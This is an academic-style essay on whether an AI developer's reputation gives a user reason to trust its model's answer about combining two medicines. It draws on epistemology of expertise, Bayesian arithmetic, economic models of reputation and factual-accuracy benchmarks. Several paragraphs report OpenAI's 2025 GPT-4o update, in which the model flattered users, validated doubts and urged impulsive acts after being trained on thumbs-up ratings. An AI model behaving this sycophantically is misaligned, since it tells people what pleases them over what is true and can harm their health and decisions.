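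Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence, but a novice who can't answer the questions in a field seems unable to tell how often an expert has answered them correctly. He replies that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it later. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special knowledge, and a novice can recognize this without having that knowledge.

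If the user takes both medicines and feels fine, this hardly shows that the combination is safe, since an interaction may harm only some patients or take months to appear. In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Grundmann points out that laypeople can use track records mostly in fields that make predictions, and only when they can see the outcomes. For drug interactions, the user has to rely on people who have compared the assistant's answers with what pharmacologists know.

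### Whether a novice can use the evidence

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's criteria are sensible but that novices need expertise to apply them in the cases where they most need help. A well-prepared industry spokesman may out-argue a genuine scientist. Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they haven't simply deferred to one another, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to say how much deference is healthy there. In long-running disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of having something to gain. Track records are hard to judge even in everyday life. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

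Levy compares novices who try to settle such matters with experts who make judgements outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. An expert on how viruses evolve is not a reliable judge of whether a lockdown does more good than harm. A novice has even less relevant knowledge, so learning that a belief came from a novice's attempt to settle such a matter is a reason to doubt it.

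Levy thinks novices use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its graduates or from a journal to the claims it publishes. This works well for people whose trust was well placed to begin with, so he doesn't conclude that novices should believe nobody. People who distrust climate science often reason in the same way but start by trusting less reliable sources, and telling them to check credentials won't help. In the medicine case, the user's confidence in the developer is therefore only as well founded as her trust in the newspapers, friends or employer she learned its reputation from.

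Levy also uses ChatGPT as an example of a record that a novice can judge. He has little hope of understanding how it works, but he can see when it breaks down, because it then produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But the user should worry about fluent answers that are wrong, because she can't recognize the error.

Jarczewski could reply that the novice doesn't have to apply the criteria, because the community has applied them for her. That helps, but she still has to decide which community's opinion to follow, and Alec's community had applied the criteria badly.

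A better reply is that comparing AI models can be easier than judging between rival climate experts. Researchers can put the same questions to several assistants and mark the answers against an agreed reference, as in the test of Gemini and Copilot on cancer drugs. A user can then see which assistant scored higher without knowing any pharmacology. But she has to trust that the researchers chose fair questions and marked the answers correctly, so Levy is right that trust is still needed.

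Grundmann defends trust in the researchers by arguing that laypeople can know in general terms how science selects its members, through training, open competition and critical scrutiny. They can therefore presume that working scientists have at least minimal expertise, and then go by what most of them agree on. The presumption no longer holds if the selection has gone wrong, as it did in the Soviet Union when the state backed Lysenko's false theories of heredity. Levy might call this one more extension of trust, but it starts from something that many laypeople have good reason to believe. The argument doesn't support trust in developers, since no comparable procedure decides who may sell an AI model.

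Grundmann himself puts little weight on reputation as such. He points out that awards and titles mostly reflect past competence, which may not last. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he came to deny that a virus causes AIDS. Grundmann also says that relying on experts' good opinion is circular, because a layperson must already know who the experts are. The user avoids this circularity only if she has another reason to respect the people whose opinion she follows.

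### Track records and early luck

Even a complete and public track record can point people to the wrong source. In *Track Records*, Huang shows this with a computer simulation in which scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. The six possible answers range from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each of 100 rounds, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her opinion, some more accurately than others. She then moves towards the average opinion of the colleagues who have predicted the tosses best so far. Some scientists listen only to the top 5%, others to anyone in the top half. Everyone can see everyone else's full record.

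Huang compared this community with one in which the scientists ranked each other in the same way but ignored each other's opinions. Listening to the best predictors made the community less accurate on average over 600 runs. It also greatly weakened the link between a scientist's recognition and the accuracy of her opinions.

After a few coin tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance, and the others move towards their opinions. Longer records would normally show that these scientists were just lucky, but by then most of the community holds similar views, and track records can't separate people who make nearly the same predictions. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who estimates 70% will hardly outperform someone who estimates 72%.

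Huang tried two remedies. The scientists' accuracy improved greatly when they waited until the 51st round before listening to anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose whom to listen to at random. Neither remedy is easy to apply in real life. Waiting has significant drawbacks, and each scientist does better by listening to those with good records, even if the community would benefit if some didn't.

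Other models give more optimistic results. Huang discusses one by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which the reliable members of a community end up investigating and the rest listen to them. In that model, people learn slowly whom to consult, see results only from those they consulted, and can change how many people they listen to. Whether track records help therefore depends partly on how quickly reputations spread and how free people are to ignore them. Huang also concedes that once opinions have converged, it matters less which scientist an outsider picks.

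Her result carries over to AI developers only in part. In her simulation, the scientists' own opinions get worse because they listen to lucky colleagues. A model doesn't become less accurate because users admire its developer, although something similar could happen if other developers copied the leading company's models or methods. The problem of early luck does carry over, because it affects any short record. A model that is right 75% of the time has about a 24% chance of answering five independent test questions correctly, but only about a 0.3% chance of answering 20 out of 20. A developer that became famous after a handful of impressive answers may not have earned its reputation yet.

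### How much a reputation raises the probability

Suppose there are two kinds of developer, reliable and less reliable. On questions like the user's, models from reliable developers are right 95% of the time, and models from less reliable ones are right 75% of the time. Before she hears anything about this developer, the user thinks it is equally likely to be either kind, so she expects its model to be right 85% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of reliable developers and 40% of less reliable ones are well regarded.

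Among 100 developers of each kind, then, 80 reliable and 40 less reliable ones have a good reputation. If the user learns that her developer is well regarded, the chance that it is reliable rises from 50% to 80 out of 120, or 67%. The accuracy she should expect is

(2/3 × 95%) + (1/3 × 75%) = 88.3%.

The reputation has raised her estimate by 3.3 percentage points. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of a good reputation if the developer is reliable divided by the probability if it isn't, which here is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies her prior odds that the developer is reliable by this ratio, so even odds would become two to one.

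Now suppose that less reliable developers spend heavily on marketing, and 70% of them become well regarded. The well-regarded developers now include 70 less reliable ones as well as the same 80 reliable ones. The chance that the user's developer is reliable is only 53%, and the expected accuracy is 85.7%, barely more than if she had never heard of the company. The table shows how the result changes when the share of reliable developers who are well regarded stays at 80%.

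| Less reliable developers who are well regarded | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a well-regarded developer is reliable | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 50% | 85.0% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 85.7% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 91.0% |
| 5% | 16 | 94% | 93.8% |

The value of a good reputation thus depends heavily on how often less reliable developers have one too. If every reliable developer were well regarded, rather than 80% of them, the expected accuracy in the original example would rise only from 88.3% to 89.3%. If instead 20% of less reliable developers were well regarded, rather than 40%, it would rise to 91.0%.

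To find out how strongly a good reputation indicates reliability, the user would have to check how many developers whose models did badly in tests were admired anyway. This is easy to overlook, because people who defend a reputation tend to think of admired companies that make good products. Those examples show only that reliable developers are often well regarded.

A missing reputation is evidence too. In the original example, 20 reliable and 60 less reliable developers are not well regarded, so an answer from one of their models has an expected accuracy of 80%. This five-point drop is larger than the gain from a good reputation. The lower estimate is also unfair to the 20 reliable developers, who may be newcomers whose models few people have tried. Jarczewski has a similar worry about experts who go unrecognised because of prejudice or because they are new to a field.

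The starting odds also matter. If only one developer in ten were reliable, a good reputation would raise the chance that a developer is reliable from 10% to 18%, so a well-regarded developer would still probably be one of the less reliable ones.

These figures are invented, and real developers differ by degrees rather than falling into two kinds. The example still shows that even an excellent reputation can raise a model's expected accuracy only up to a limit, which is 95% here because the best developers' models still make mistakes. At 88.3%, about 12 answers in 100 would be wrong, which is a lot for questions about combining medicines.

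### What the reputation is for

In the calculation, a reliable developer was one whose models correctly answer questions like the user's. But people may admire a company for something else. If accurate and inaccurate developers are equally likely to be famous, the likelihood ratio for fame is 1, and learning that a developer is famous should leave the user's estimate at 85%. Developers can become famous through their size, advertising or lawsuits. Grundmann notes that even among scholars, controversial papers tend to attract many citations.

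Capability is closer to what she needs, but it isn't the same as accuracy. Grundmann distinguishes how often a person's beliefs are true from what Goldman calls "power", the ability to form many true beliefs. Someone who suspends judgement on almost everything may hardly ever be wrong, but be little help to anyone with a question. Conversely, a model that attempts every question and solves many hard ones may deserve its reputation for capability and still state more falsehoods than a weaker model that indicates when it doesn't have an answer.

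Safety is also a separate quality. An assistant that declined all questions about drug interactions, as the psychiatric model MIND generally did, would avoid giving dangerous answers but wouldn't help anyone who asked about them. People also use "safety" for goals that have little to do with wrong answers, such as preventing terrorists from using a model to build weapons or keeping very powerful future systems under human control.

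A public dispute about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much a developer's reputation matters. On 18 November 2026, ahead of the company's planned stock-market listing, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It also says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the signatories. According to Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), they included Nobel and Turing Award winners, as well as "Beff Jezos", a well-known advocate of faster AI development.

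Anthropic had already defended its record when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company's claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and reports that it cited its tests for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic came first of nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* and led in five of the six areas graded, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports, but its overall grade was only a C+. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Goldman holds that an expert must know more than most people and also clear a fixed threshold, since someone can be better informed than a badly misinformed public and still not know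 much. Similarly, Anthropic could be the safest of the nine companies without being safe. Max Tegmark, who founded and chairs the institute, signed the statement.

Goldman's criteria help a little in weighing the dispute. Anthropic has an obvious interest in defending itself, and some signatories run or helped to found other AI companies. Several signatories are eminent in physics, economics or law and may be trespassing, in Levy's sense, when they speak about AI, while others, such as Judea Pearl and Thomas Dietterich, have spent their careers in the field. A novice cannot settle the matter by counting names, since signatories who followed one another's lead would add little evidence. Whether the statement corrects an inflated reputation or unfairly damages a deserved one depends on whether its charges are true, which the user is badly placed to judge.

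She doesn't need to settle it to decide what to believe about her painkiller. How careful a company is about self-improving AI doesn't determine how good its model is on drug interactions. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is more relevant, because it concerns the company's candour. If it were true, she would have some reason to trust what Anthropic publishes about its models' accuracy less.

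The index doesn't measure how often a model is right either, though wrong answers might count under one of its six areas, current harms. The other five are risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports a related criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. She says Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, the company could fully deserve its reputation for safety, in the sense it has emphasised, and that would still not be much reason to believe its model about two medicines.

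Jarczewski observes that a reputation always belongs to a particular community, so a source may have standing in one and none in another. Programmers may admire a developer because its models write good code, and investors may admire it because its revenue is growing. The opinion of pharmacists who have checked its models' answers about medicines would be more useful to the user than either.

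## Whether reputation gives a developer reason to be accurate

If a developer with a good reputation would lose customers over wrong answers, it has a reason to keep its models accurate. A user then has a reason to expect the next answer to be as good as earlier ones, based on the developer's incentives as well as its record. But the developer has this incentive only if it would lose something when its model gets her question wrong.

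### What trusting a company would require

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that trust often rests on self-interest of this kind. I trust you, he wrote in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), because I think you have an interest in taking my interests seriously in the matter at hand (quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records). You want our relationship to continue, so my interests become part of yours. A village pharmacist who lives off her regular customers fits this description well. The developer of a popular assistant would hardly notice if one user left, but it wants to keep users in general. On Hardin's account, the user can trust it about her painkiller only if that wish gives it a reason to get drug interactions right. It may not, because companies can also keep users by being quick, cheap or pleasant.

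According to the philosopher Katherine Hawley, as Bennett (2023) presents her view in *Trusting groups*, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has committed to doing it and to rely on her to follow through. A man whose colleague always packs too much lunch can plan on eating her leftovers, but he trusts her to feed him only if he believes she has promised to. By this standard, a user who trusts a developer to give correct answers is usually mistaken about what the developer has promised, since most developers' terms disclaim accuracy.

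Hawley herself doubted that the idea of trustworthiness adds much for organisations. She argued that people need it for individuals because individuals have no general duty to be reliable, so it matters which duties they have taken on. But people can require institutions, or at least public ones, to be reliable in the ways that matter. If a company's report misleads them, they can resent whoever was responsible without knowing who it was, as they would if they found graffiti on their front door. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations*, Hawley compares a group's statement to a reading from a complex machine. The people who design, operate and maintain the machine must ensure that its readings are accurate, though none of them asserts what it displays. An AI model's answer is almost literally such a reading. If Hawley is right, users need to ask only how reliable the developer is.

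Bennett replies that companies do take on commitments, for example when they sign contracts or run factories under pollution laws, and that these commitments survive changes of staff. An organisation can also be too dysfunctional to keep its promises even if everyone in it means well. So judging the company is different from judging its employees.

Bennett also distinguishes trusting a company from relying on its motives. Someone who disapproves of profit-driven drug companies could still have relied on their desire for profit to produce a Covid vaccine quickly. Similarly, an AI developer that only wants to protect its name would have no reason to be accurate where nobody could catch its mistakes, whereas one committed to accuracy would still try to be.

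In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that judging whether an institution is trustworthy means judging whether it is honest in its claims and commitments, competent at the relevant tasks, and reliably both. She thinks it foolish to aim simply for more trust. Bernie Madoff's clients trusted him with billions of dollars, and he defrauded them for almost two decades. An AI company that met her standard would be candid about what its models get wrong, have the skill to make them accurate about medicines, and maintain both from one release to the next. Publishing test results would not be enough if users could not understand or assess them.

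O'Neill's co-author, James Bardrick, was then head of the bank Citi's business in Britain. He says that "a set of desired reputations with our key stakeholders is our ultimate goal," and he wants Citi to earn them by behaving better. But a company with that goal has most reason to work on whatever its reputation depends on, which may not be accuracy when its product is an AI assistant.

### What a good name is worth

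In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), the economists Klein and Leffler asked when a company that places no value on honesty would still deliver the quality it promised. They assumed that no court would enforce the promise and that buyers could not judge quality before paying. They also assumed that if the company cheated one buyer, every other buyer would know by the next period and stop buying.

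Even then, fear of exposure may not keep the company honest. If competition has pushed the price down to what good quality costs to produce, an honest company makes no profit, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it will cheat. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality, so nobody will sell anything better. Honesty is more profitable only if the price is far enough above cost that the future profits a company would lose by cheating exceed the one-off gain. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than other workers of equal skill because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

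Econlib, an economics reference site, describes a brand name's value as collateral. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reaches a similar conclusion about sellers who could profit from cutting quality until buyers notice. He adds that the higher price for high quality also repays a seller for investing in its reputation.

A simple formula extends the argument to poor quality that may go unnoticed. In each period, a company charges a price *p* and spends either *cH* on high quality or *cL* on low quality. The discount factor *d* is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. If the company cuts quality, there is a chance *q* in each period that customers notice, in which case they all leave. Honest quality pays if

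(p − cH) / (1 − d) ≥ (p − cL) / (1 − d(1 − q)).

The left side is the present value of staying honest permanently, and the right side is the value of cutting quality until customers notice. An AI developer might cut quality by answering medical questions with a cheaper model, or by not paying pharmacists to check a sample of answers before a release.

Suppose the price is 10, high quality costs 6, low quality costs 4 and the discount factor is 0.9. An honest company earns 4 per period, which is worth 4 / 0.1 = 40. A company that cuts quality earns 6 per period until customers notice. This is worth 6 if they are certain to notice in the first period and 60 if they never do. Cutting quality is more profitable than honesty when *q*, the chance that customers notice in a given period, is below about 5.6%, which means that they take more than 18 periods to notice on average.

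| Chance per period that customers notice | Value of cutting quality at a price of 10 | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 31.6 | 8.2 |
| 5.6% | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 55.0 | 28.2 |

A higher price makes both strategies more profitable, but honesty gains more because an honest company keeps collecting that price. Klein and Leffler note that the premium has to be larger if buyers don't share everything they know, forget what they have learned, or keep being replaced by newcomers. The last column shows how quickly the premium grows. If customers have only a 1% chance of noticing, honesty pays only at a price of 28.2, nearly five times what high quality costs. Buyers may not think the product is worth that much, in which case no price would keep the company honest.

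A company's reason to be honest also depends on how much it values future profits. If the discount factor falls to 0.8, customers need a 12.5% chance of noticing to keep the company honest at a price of 10. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it, or fears running out of money, values profits years away less, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. Many people use AI assistants without paying, and the developer has a reason to keep them only if it expects to earn money from them in another way, such as later subscriptions or advertising.

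Klein and Leffler treat heavy advertising spending as a good sign, because a company can't recover the money if its customers leave and so would be unlikely to spend it unless it planned to keep them. But advertising shows only that a company expects its customers to stay, which is evidence of quality only if poor quality would drive them away. This condition reconciles their view with the earlier example, in which marketing made a good reputation less informative.

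### Errors that nobody notices

Klein and Leffler had in mind products like hamburgers, whose quality buyers discover by eating them. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. The brake repair in Levy's example is a credence good.

Users are more likely to notice some of an AI assistant's errors than others. A programmer finds out within minutes that a piece of code won't run, and a traveller finds out that a restaurant has closed when he gets there. But someone who asks whether she can take two medicines together may never find out that the answer was wrong. A developer could therefore take great care over code and little over drug interactions, and still have an excellent reputation.

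Reputation can reward quality even when buyers judge it imperfectly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets in which buyers have only a rough idea of a product's quality even after using it. Better companies still ended up with more customers, because fewer left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in others. This requires quality to affect customers' satisfaction. With answers about drug interactions, accuracy may affect satisfaction very little, and a correct "no" may even please users less than an incorrect "yes".

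*Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982) shows that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a delay. If a harmful interaction takes a year to appear, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The best reply is that a large developer's risk of exposure doesn't depend on any one user noticing an error. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 dangerously wrong answers in a period, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%, which is above the break-even point in the example. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that the larger a company is, the more likely a buyer's family and friends have also used it, so news of poor quality reaches her sooner.

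However, people already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a single published mistake wouldn't make every customer leave, contrary to the formula's assumption. To damage the developer's reputation, someone would have to show that its models make more mistakes than its rivals' models do. Users can't show this by sharing their experiences, but outside testers can, so independent testing can strengthen the developer's incentive to be accurate, which helps even users who never read the results.

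Buyers also need to know whose product they are using. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers don't know, the damage from one company's poor quality falls on the whole industry, and each company has less reason to keep its quality up. The same could happen when a deployer builds an assistant on someone else's model without naming the developer. Users would blame the deployer or chatbots in general, and the developer's reputation would suffer little.

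A developer's efforts to reduce visible errors may also reduce hidden ones. Most developers use the same model for code and medical questions, so training it to reason more carefully about code may also improve its medical answers. The size of this effect would have to be measured. The developer would still need to do any work specific to the medical answers, such as having pharmacists check them.

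### When users reward a pleasing answer

In the formula, customers dislike poor quality as soon as they notice it, but many users liked OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o for the wrong reasons. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

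OpenAI traced the problem to how it had trained the update. During one stage of training, a model writes responses, the company scores them on measures such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

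OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The episode partly supports the reputation argument, because people complained and a large company withdrew its product within days. But the flattery was blatant, and users in the trial had still liked it. A milder tendency to tell people what they want to hear might have lasted much longer. The user with the bad back is hoping for a "yes", so she might well give it a thumbs-up even if it is wrong.

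The formula can include this effect. Suppose pleasing but less accurate answers make people use the assistant more, which raises the developer's income from 10 to 11 per period until users notice the errors. The chance of detection needed to keep the developer honest then rises from 5.6% to 8.3%. Competition for users could make this worse, because a developer that refused to flatter people might lose them to one that flattered them.

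In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with advice people come to regret, but less with questions about drug interactions, where someone could be satisfied with a wrong answer for years.

In the later statement, OpenAI made the more useful promise to treat deception and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials went well. It had already tested its models for both, but mostly to track progress rather than to decide on releases. A user could trust OpenAI, in Hawley's sense, to keep this promise, though it covers how the company decides on releases, not any particular answer.

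A developer that sells advertising also has reason to please advertisers. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe how ads reached AI assistants. The search company Perplexity began testing ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later. By January 2026, they were also appearing in Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. On 16 January, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", but now promised that it could preserve users' trust. OpenAI said that it would label the ads, keep them separate from answers and away from sensitive topics such as health, and not let them influence what ChatGPT told people.

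Schneier and Sanders are not reassured by a developer's interest in its reputation. They imagine an assistant recommending a hotel chain because its developer is paid for each mention, and they think a conversation could influence people more subtly than a list of search results. They also point to Google's search pages, where users sometimes can't tell paid placements from ordinary results. Someone who asks which painkiller to buy would have the same difficulty if an assistant favoured an advertiser's brand.

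In Hardin's terms, the company would then have reason to take the advertiser's interests into account when they conflicted with the user's. But advertising also gives a developer a reason to keep people who pay nothing, and so not to disappoint them. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether anyone would find out that payments had changed the answers. OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate from its answers helps because outsiders can partly check it, for example by comparing answers people get with and without ads.

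### Customers who test, courts, and costly decisions

Some customers are much better than individual users at noticing errors. Before a hospital buys an assistant, its pharmacists can ask the assistant several hundred questions and grade the answers, and the hospital can test it again after each update. OpenAI's business terms give customers a reason to do this by making them responsible for evaluating output. A developer that wants contracts with hospitals needs its model to be accurate about medicines, even if its other users can't recognize errors. Individual users also benefit if they get the same model, but they benefit less if the hospital's version uses a different model or has access to a drug-interaction database that theirs lacks.

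In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) suggest that companies more committed to users' rights and welfare may gain an advantage with businesses, regulators and safety-conscious consumers. They also warn that companies that fail to correct inaccuracy and sycophancy risk losing customers and being sued.

Legal liability can make a wrong answer expensive even if no customer leaves. Klein and Leffler deliberately left the courts out of their model, so liability adds to the incentive they describe. Liability also appears to affect what developers do. Aaronson and Moreno report that the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Seven other plaintiffs later sued over how the chatbot had responded to people in sensitive situations. OpenAI refined its models and, after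 a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, set up a committee of eight experts to advise it on users' mental well-being.

The family in the Raine case had found the conversations, but someone whose kidneys slowly fail may not suspect the assistant. Even if she did, she would have to prove that its answer caused the damage. So liability is also weakest for errors that are hard to notice. The pressure may also fall more on the company as a whole than on the people who could fix the problem. Aaronson and Moreno checked the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found no employee, manager or board member identified as accountable for responsible AI. This makes it harder to follow Hawley's approach, which is to direct praise and blame at the individuals who keep an organisation reliable.

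A developer can also show that it cares about more than immediate sales by giving some of them up. OpenAI's promise of May 2025 is a step towards this, since blocking a release that users liked in trials would probably reduce its sales. A developer would go further if it kept such a promise and held back a finished model that had failed alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

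A careful company would be more likely to do this than a careless one, so the decision would be some evidence of care. Whether the company acted from principle or to avoid embarrassment, the decision would protect users from models that fail such tests. The user with the bad back would learn less from it, because a company could be strict about deception and flattery and still release a model that is wrong, without being deceptive, about which medicines are safe together.

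## From the developer's record to this model and this question

In step (c) of her reasoning, the user applies the developer's record to the answer in front of her. But that answer belongs to several groups, each with its own accuracy: answers from this developer's models, answers from this version of this model, answers to medical questions, and answers to questions worded like hers. A developer's models might answer 95% of all questions correctly, 90% of medical ones and 70% of those about drug interactions in people with weak kidneys. If the user has weak kidneys, the 95% figure badly overstates the chance that her answer is right.

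A reference class is the group of past cases used to estimate a chance, and the reference class problem is how to choose one. Life insurers face it when a 40-year-old motorcyclist who has never smoked applies for cover, because 40-year-olds, motorcyclists and non-smokers die at different rates. Reliabilists, the externalists who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, call their version the generality problem. The user's belief came from asking an AI model and, more specifically, from asking this version about painkillers in one hurried sentence. Until reliabilists specify which process counts, they can't say whether her belief is justified.

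A narrower class resembles her case more closely but contains fewer cases, so accuracy within it is harder to estimate. If testers ask an assistant 10 questions about painkillers and blood pressure tablets and it gets 9 right, its long-run accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If they ask 1,000 general medical questions and it gets 900 right, the range shrinks to about 88% to 92%, but most of those questions are nothing like hers. The narrowest possible class contains only her own question, asked once. The assistant's accuracy on that class is either 0% or 100%, and she can't tell which without already knowing whether its answer is right.

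A developer's name covers a very wide range of models and subjects. Judging an answer by that name would do little harm if accuracy varied a lot between developers but hardly at all among each developer's models and subjects. Tests can show whether it varies this way.

### Reliable for whom

Computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, extends reliabilism to machines too complex for anyone to check step by step. As Schmidt and Blatt explain in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), the theory makes two demands. The belief must come from a computational process that really is reliable, and the people who depend on the process must be able to give reasons for thinking so. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, which in the medicine case might look like this:

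- verification and validation, such as comparing the assistant's answers with a pharmacy reference work
- robustness analysis, such as checking that an answer survives a change of wording
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge, such as the judgement of people who build or study these systems

None of these requires the user to understand how the model produces its sentences, which is much of the theory's appeal. But all four concern a particular process, and a company runs many. The developer's reputation is relevant mainly to the third, and only to the extent that its earlier systems resemble this model.

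Schmidt and Blatt think the theory stops too early, because a machine's output doesn't become a belief until someone interprets it. Their example is a rescue robot that labels objects in its camera images. When the screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain there is a door, while someone who knows the robot's limits stays cautious. So the same output is part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could think a contaminated laboratory is clean.

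The user with the bad back could go wrong in a similar way. If the assistant tells her that the combination is safe for most people with healthy kidneys and she remembers only "safe", her belief may be false even though the model was accurate. A score for people like her using the model would therefore help her more than a score for the model alone, but the large tests of developers' models don't measure this.

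Schmidt and Blatt also object that the theory sets no threshold for how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They think the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. In a well-known example they borrow, a customer who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays may know this when little depends on it, but arguably not when a missed deposit would be a disaster. Some philosophers reject this and say that the stakes affect what he should do, not what he knows. The user doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view 95% accuracy may be enough for a question about hay fever tablets and too little for a combination that could damage her kidneys.

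Few users can gather this evidence for themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions to certify systems on everyone's behalf. On their account, a certifier would have to examine a particular system in a particular use, including the training its users get, and could not rely on the company's reputation alone.

### Factual accuracy by developer and model

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so a model scores higher if it admits ignorance than if it answers wrongly.

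In the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It therefore gave a right or wrong answer to about 91% of the questions, and about 13% of those answers were wrong.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Since the rate covers only questions a model didn't get right, these models gave wrong answers to no more than about 4% of all the questions. So a user who wants as many correct answers as possible has reason to choose Anthropic's model, while one who mainly wants to avoid false answers has reason to choose one of Google's. A low rate isn't enough by itself, though, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer nearly everything. A very small model,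 LFM3-1.7B, has the next lowest rate, 8%.

A year earlier, the two companies' positions were reversed. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November 2025 that Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, at 28%, and the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three times as high. Claude Fable 5.2's current scores imply a rate of roughly 57% (12 wrong answers out of every 21 questions it didn't answer correctly). Someone who learned in 2025 that Anthropic's models usually leave questions unanswered rather than guess, and that Google's do the opposite, would now be wrong about both companies' leading models.

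Three developers also led the same test overall within about a year. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in the original paper, at 4.8. In a later set of results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33. In a still later set under the same title, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, before Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 67. The last two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the current edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

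Accuracy varied even more within each company. In the results from the Gemini 3.1 period, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 55.9%, 51.8% and 46.4%, a range of 9.5 percentage points. But OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, scored 18.3%, 33.5 points below OpenAI's best. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 43.8% with the most reasoning before answering and 29.3% with none. That 14.5-point difference within a single version is larger than the gap between the three companies' best models.

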